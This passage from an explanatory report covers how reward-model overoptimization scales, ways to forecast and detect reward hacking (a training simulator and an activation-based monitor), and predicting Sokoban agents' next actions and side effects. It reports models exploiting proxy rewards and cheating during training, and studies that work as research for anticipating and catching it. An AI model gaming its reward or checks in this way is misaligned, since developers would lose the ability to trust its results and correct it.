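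They then optimised answers against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved the model from its starting point by the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\text{new probability}/\text{old probability})$ over the answers it now gives. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gain in true reward followed

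$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are fitted separately for each method. In both cases the true reward rises and then falls. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and is back at its starting level at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is a gain of 1.8 at $d$ = 4.5, and the whole gain has disappeared by $d$ = 12.2.

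The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per question, then tested it on data they had not yet seen, with up to 60,000. The extrapolation is smaller than the increase in answers suggests, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$, from about 6 to 10.

The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so a developer could estimate the peak for a proxy of another size. The size of the model being trained mattered less than expected. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and true reward. By contrast, larger networks in the traffic simulation exploited flaws that smaller ones did not.

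Gao and colleagues also considered whether random errors in the proxy could explain the fall. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward on average. The true reward then rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Since it did fall, at least some of the errors must have been of another kind.

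Later work supports the general shape more than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model on comparisons without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true reward. The formula for reinforcement learning had half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fit about as well.

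Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, used to train the proxy. They compare the problem to picking the best of many random draws using limited information. If true rewards have a standard deviation of $s$, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question, the gain from a policy with divergence $K$ is at most

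$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Beyond a certain point, moving the model further from its start raises this limit only if the developer also collects more comparisons. The benefit of more comparisons grows very slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000, the range in the experiments, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

With Aouad and colleagues' smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true reward, and one based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%. Those results hardly distinguish the two, though larger proxies favoured the square root. Both percentages measure how well the curves fit existing results, not how well they predict new ones. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers rather than training a policy by reinforcement learning.

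To use these curves, a developer needs some measurements of the true reward or a trusted substitute for it. The curves can then show roughly how much optimisation is too much, but not how a model will raise the proxy score after the true reward peaks.

### Forecasting when cheating will start

SimHack, Deng and colleagues' simulator, is one of the few tools that forecast a kind of behaviour, in this case cheating, before a run starts. It needs the whole training plan as input because several parts of the plan besides the starting model can change how cheating develops.

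During training, questions like those Beigi and colleagues asked their coding model can give a warning some tens of steps ahead. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) looks for signs of cheating over a much shorter time, while a model is writing a single answer. A program breaks the network's activations into simpler features, and a classifier uses them to rate each word or part of a word. Signs of cheating often appeared in the activations before the answer. When the reward was loosely specified, letting the model reason for longer could strengthen these signs. The method was tested on only one benchmark, and it detects cheating in the current answer but doesn't predict whether further training will make cheating more common.

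### Predicting an agent's next five actions

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested how well an observer can predict what a trained game-playing agent will do. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

They trained four kinds of agent. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly by trying out moves in a world model, a network trained to predict what each action will lead to. DRC has no world model, but it plays better when it has more time to compute, which suggests some form of internal planning. IMPALA does not appear to plan.

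For each agent, a separate network learned to predict the next five actions from up to 50,000 recorded steps. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right. The researchers also painted a random empty square blue and had a network predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. The blue square had no effect on the game or the reward.

One approach was to give the predictor part of the agent's inner state. For MuZero, this was the sequence of moves it had explored most often while planning. The share of predictions that got all five actions right rose from 40% to 87%, which is equivalent to a rise from about 83% to 97% per action if errors were independent. Giving the predictor Thinker's plans helped about as much. For DRC and IMPALA, the predictor received the network's internal activations, which improved action predictions moderately.

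Those activations did not help predict whether DRC or IMPALA would step on the blue square. Chung and colleagues suggest that these networks ignored the square because it did not affect their reward. This is a serious limitation for foreseeing side effects, since a designer may care most about events that the reward leaves out. The world models of MuZero and Thinker did represent the square, because the researchers had trained them to predict the whole picture.

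The other approach was to simulate the agent. The researchers trained a world model alongside DRC and IMPALA, ran each agent in it for five steps and gave the result to the predictor. This worked even better than using the plans of MuZero and Thinker, for both actions and the blue square, because the world model copied the game almost perfectly. The researchers did not simulate MuZero and Thinker. Those agents would have had to plan again at every simulated step, which would have required a model that stayed accurate for ten steps instead of five. The comparison between plans and simulation is therefore also a comparison between different agents.

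For most of the games in the earlier cases, designers have the game itself and can simply run the agent in it. A learned world model is useful where they cannot, as with a car on a real road, but there the model is also likely to be worse. The researchers therefore made the world model inaccurate in three ways:

- They made its network much smaller. In one example, the simulated agent pushed a box through a wall, and the blue square disappeared.
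- They replaced the agent's action with no action 25% of the time. All five actions then take effect only about 24% of the time, but the world model always predicted a single outcome.
- They displayed the agent up to one square away from its real position. In the simulation, it vanished from the picture.

Action predictions generally lost less accuracy when they relied on plans than on simulation. A plan made with a poor world model is still the plan the agent uses to choose its moves, but a simulated agent may see pictures unlike any it saw in training and act differently than it would in the real game. For the blue square, neither approach was consistently better, since knowing the agent's next moves helps less if the world model is wrong about where they lead. These tests used only one trained agent of each kind, so some of the differences may be due to chance.
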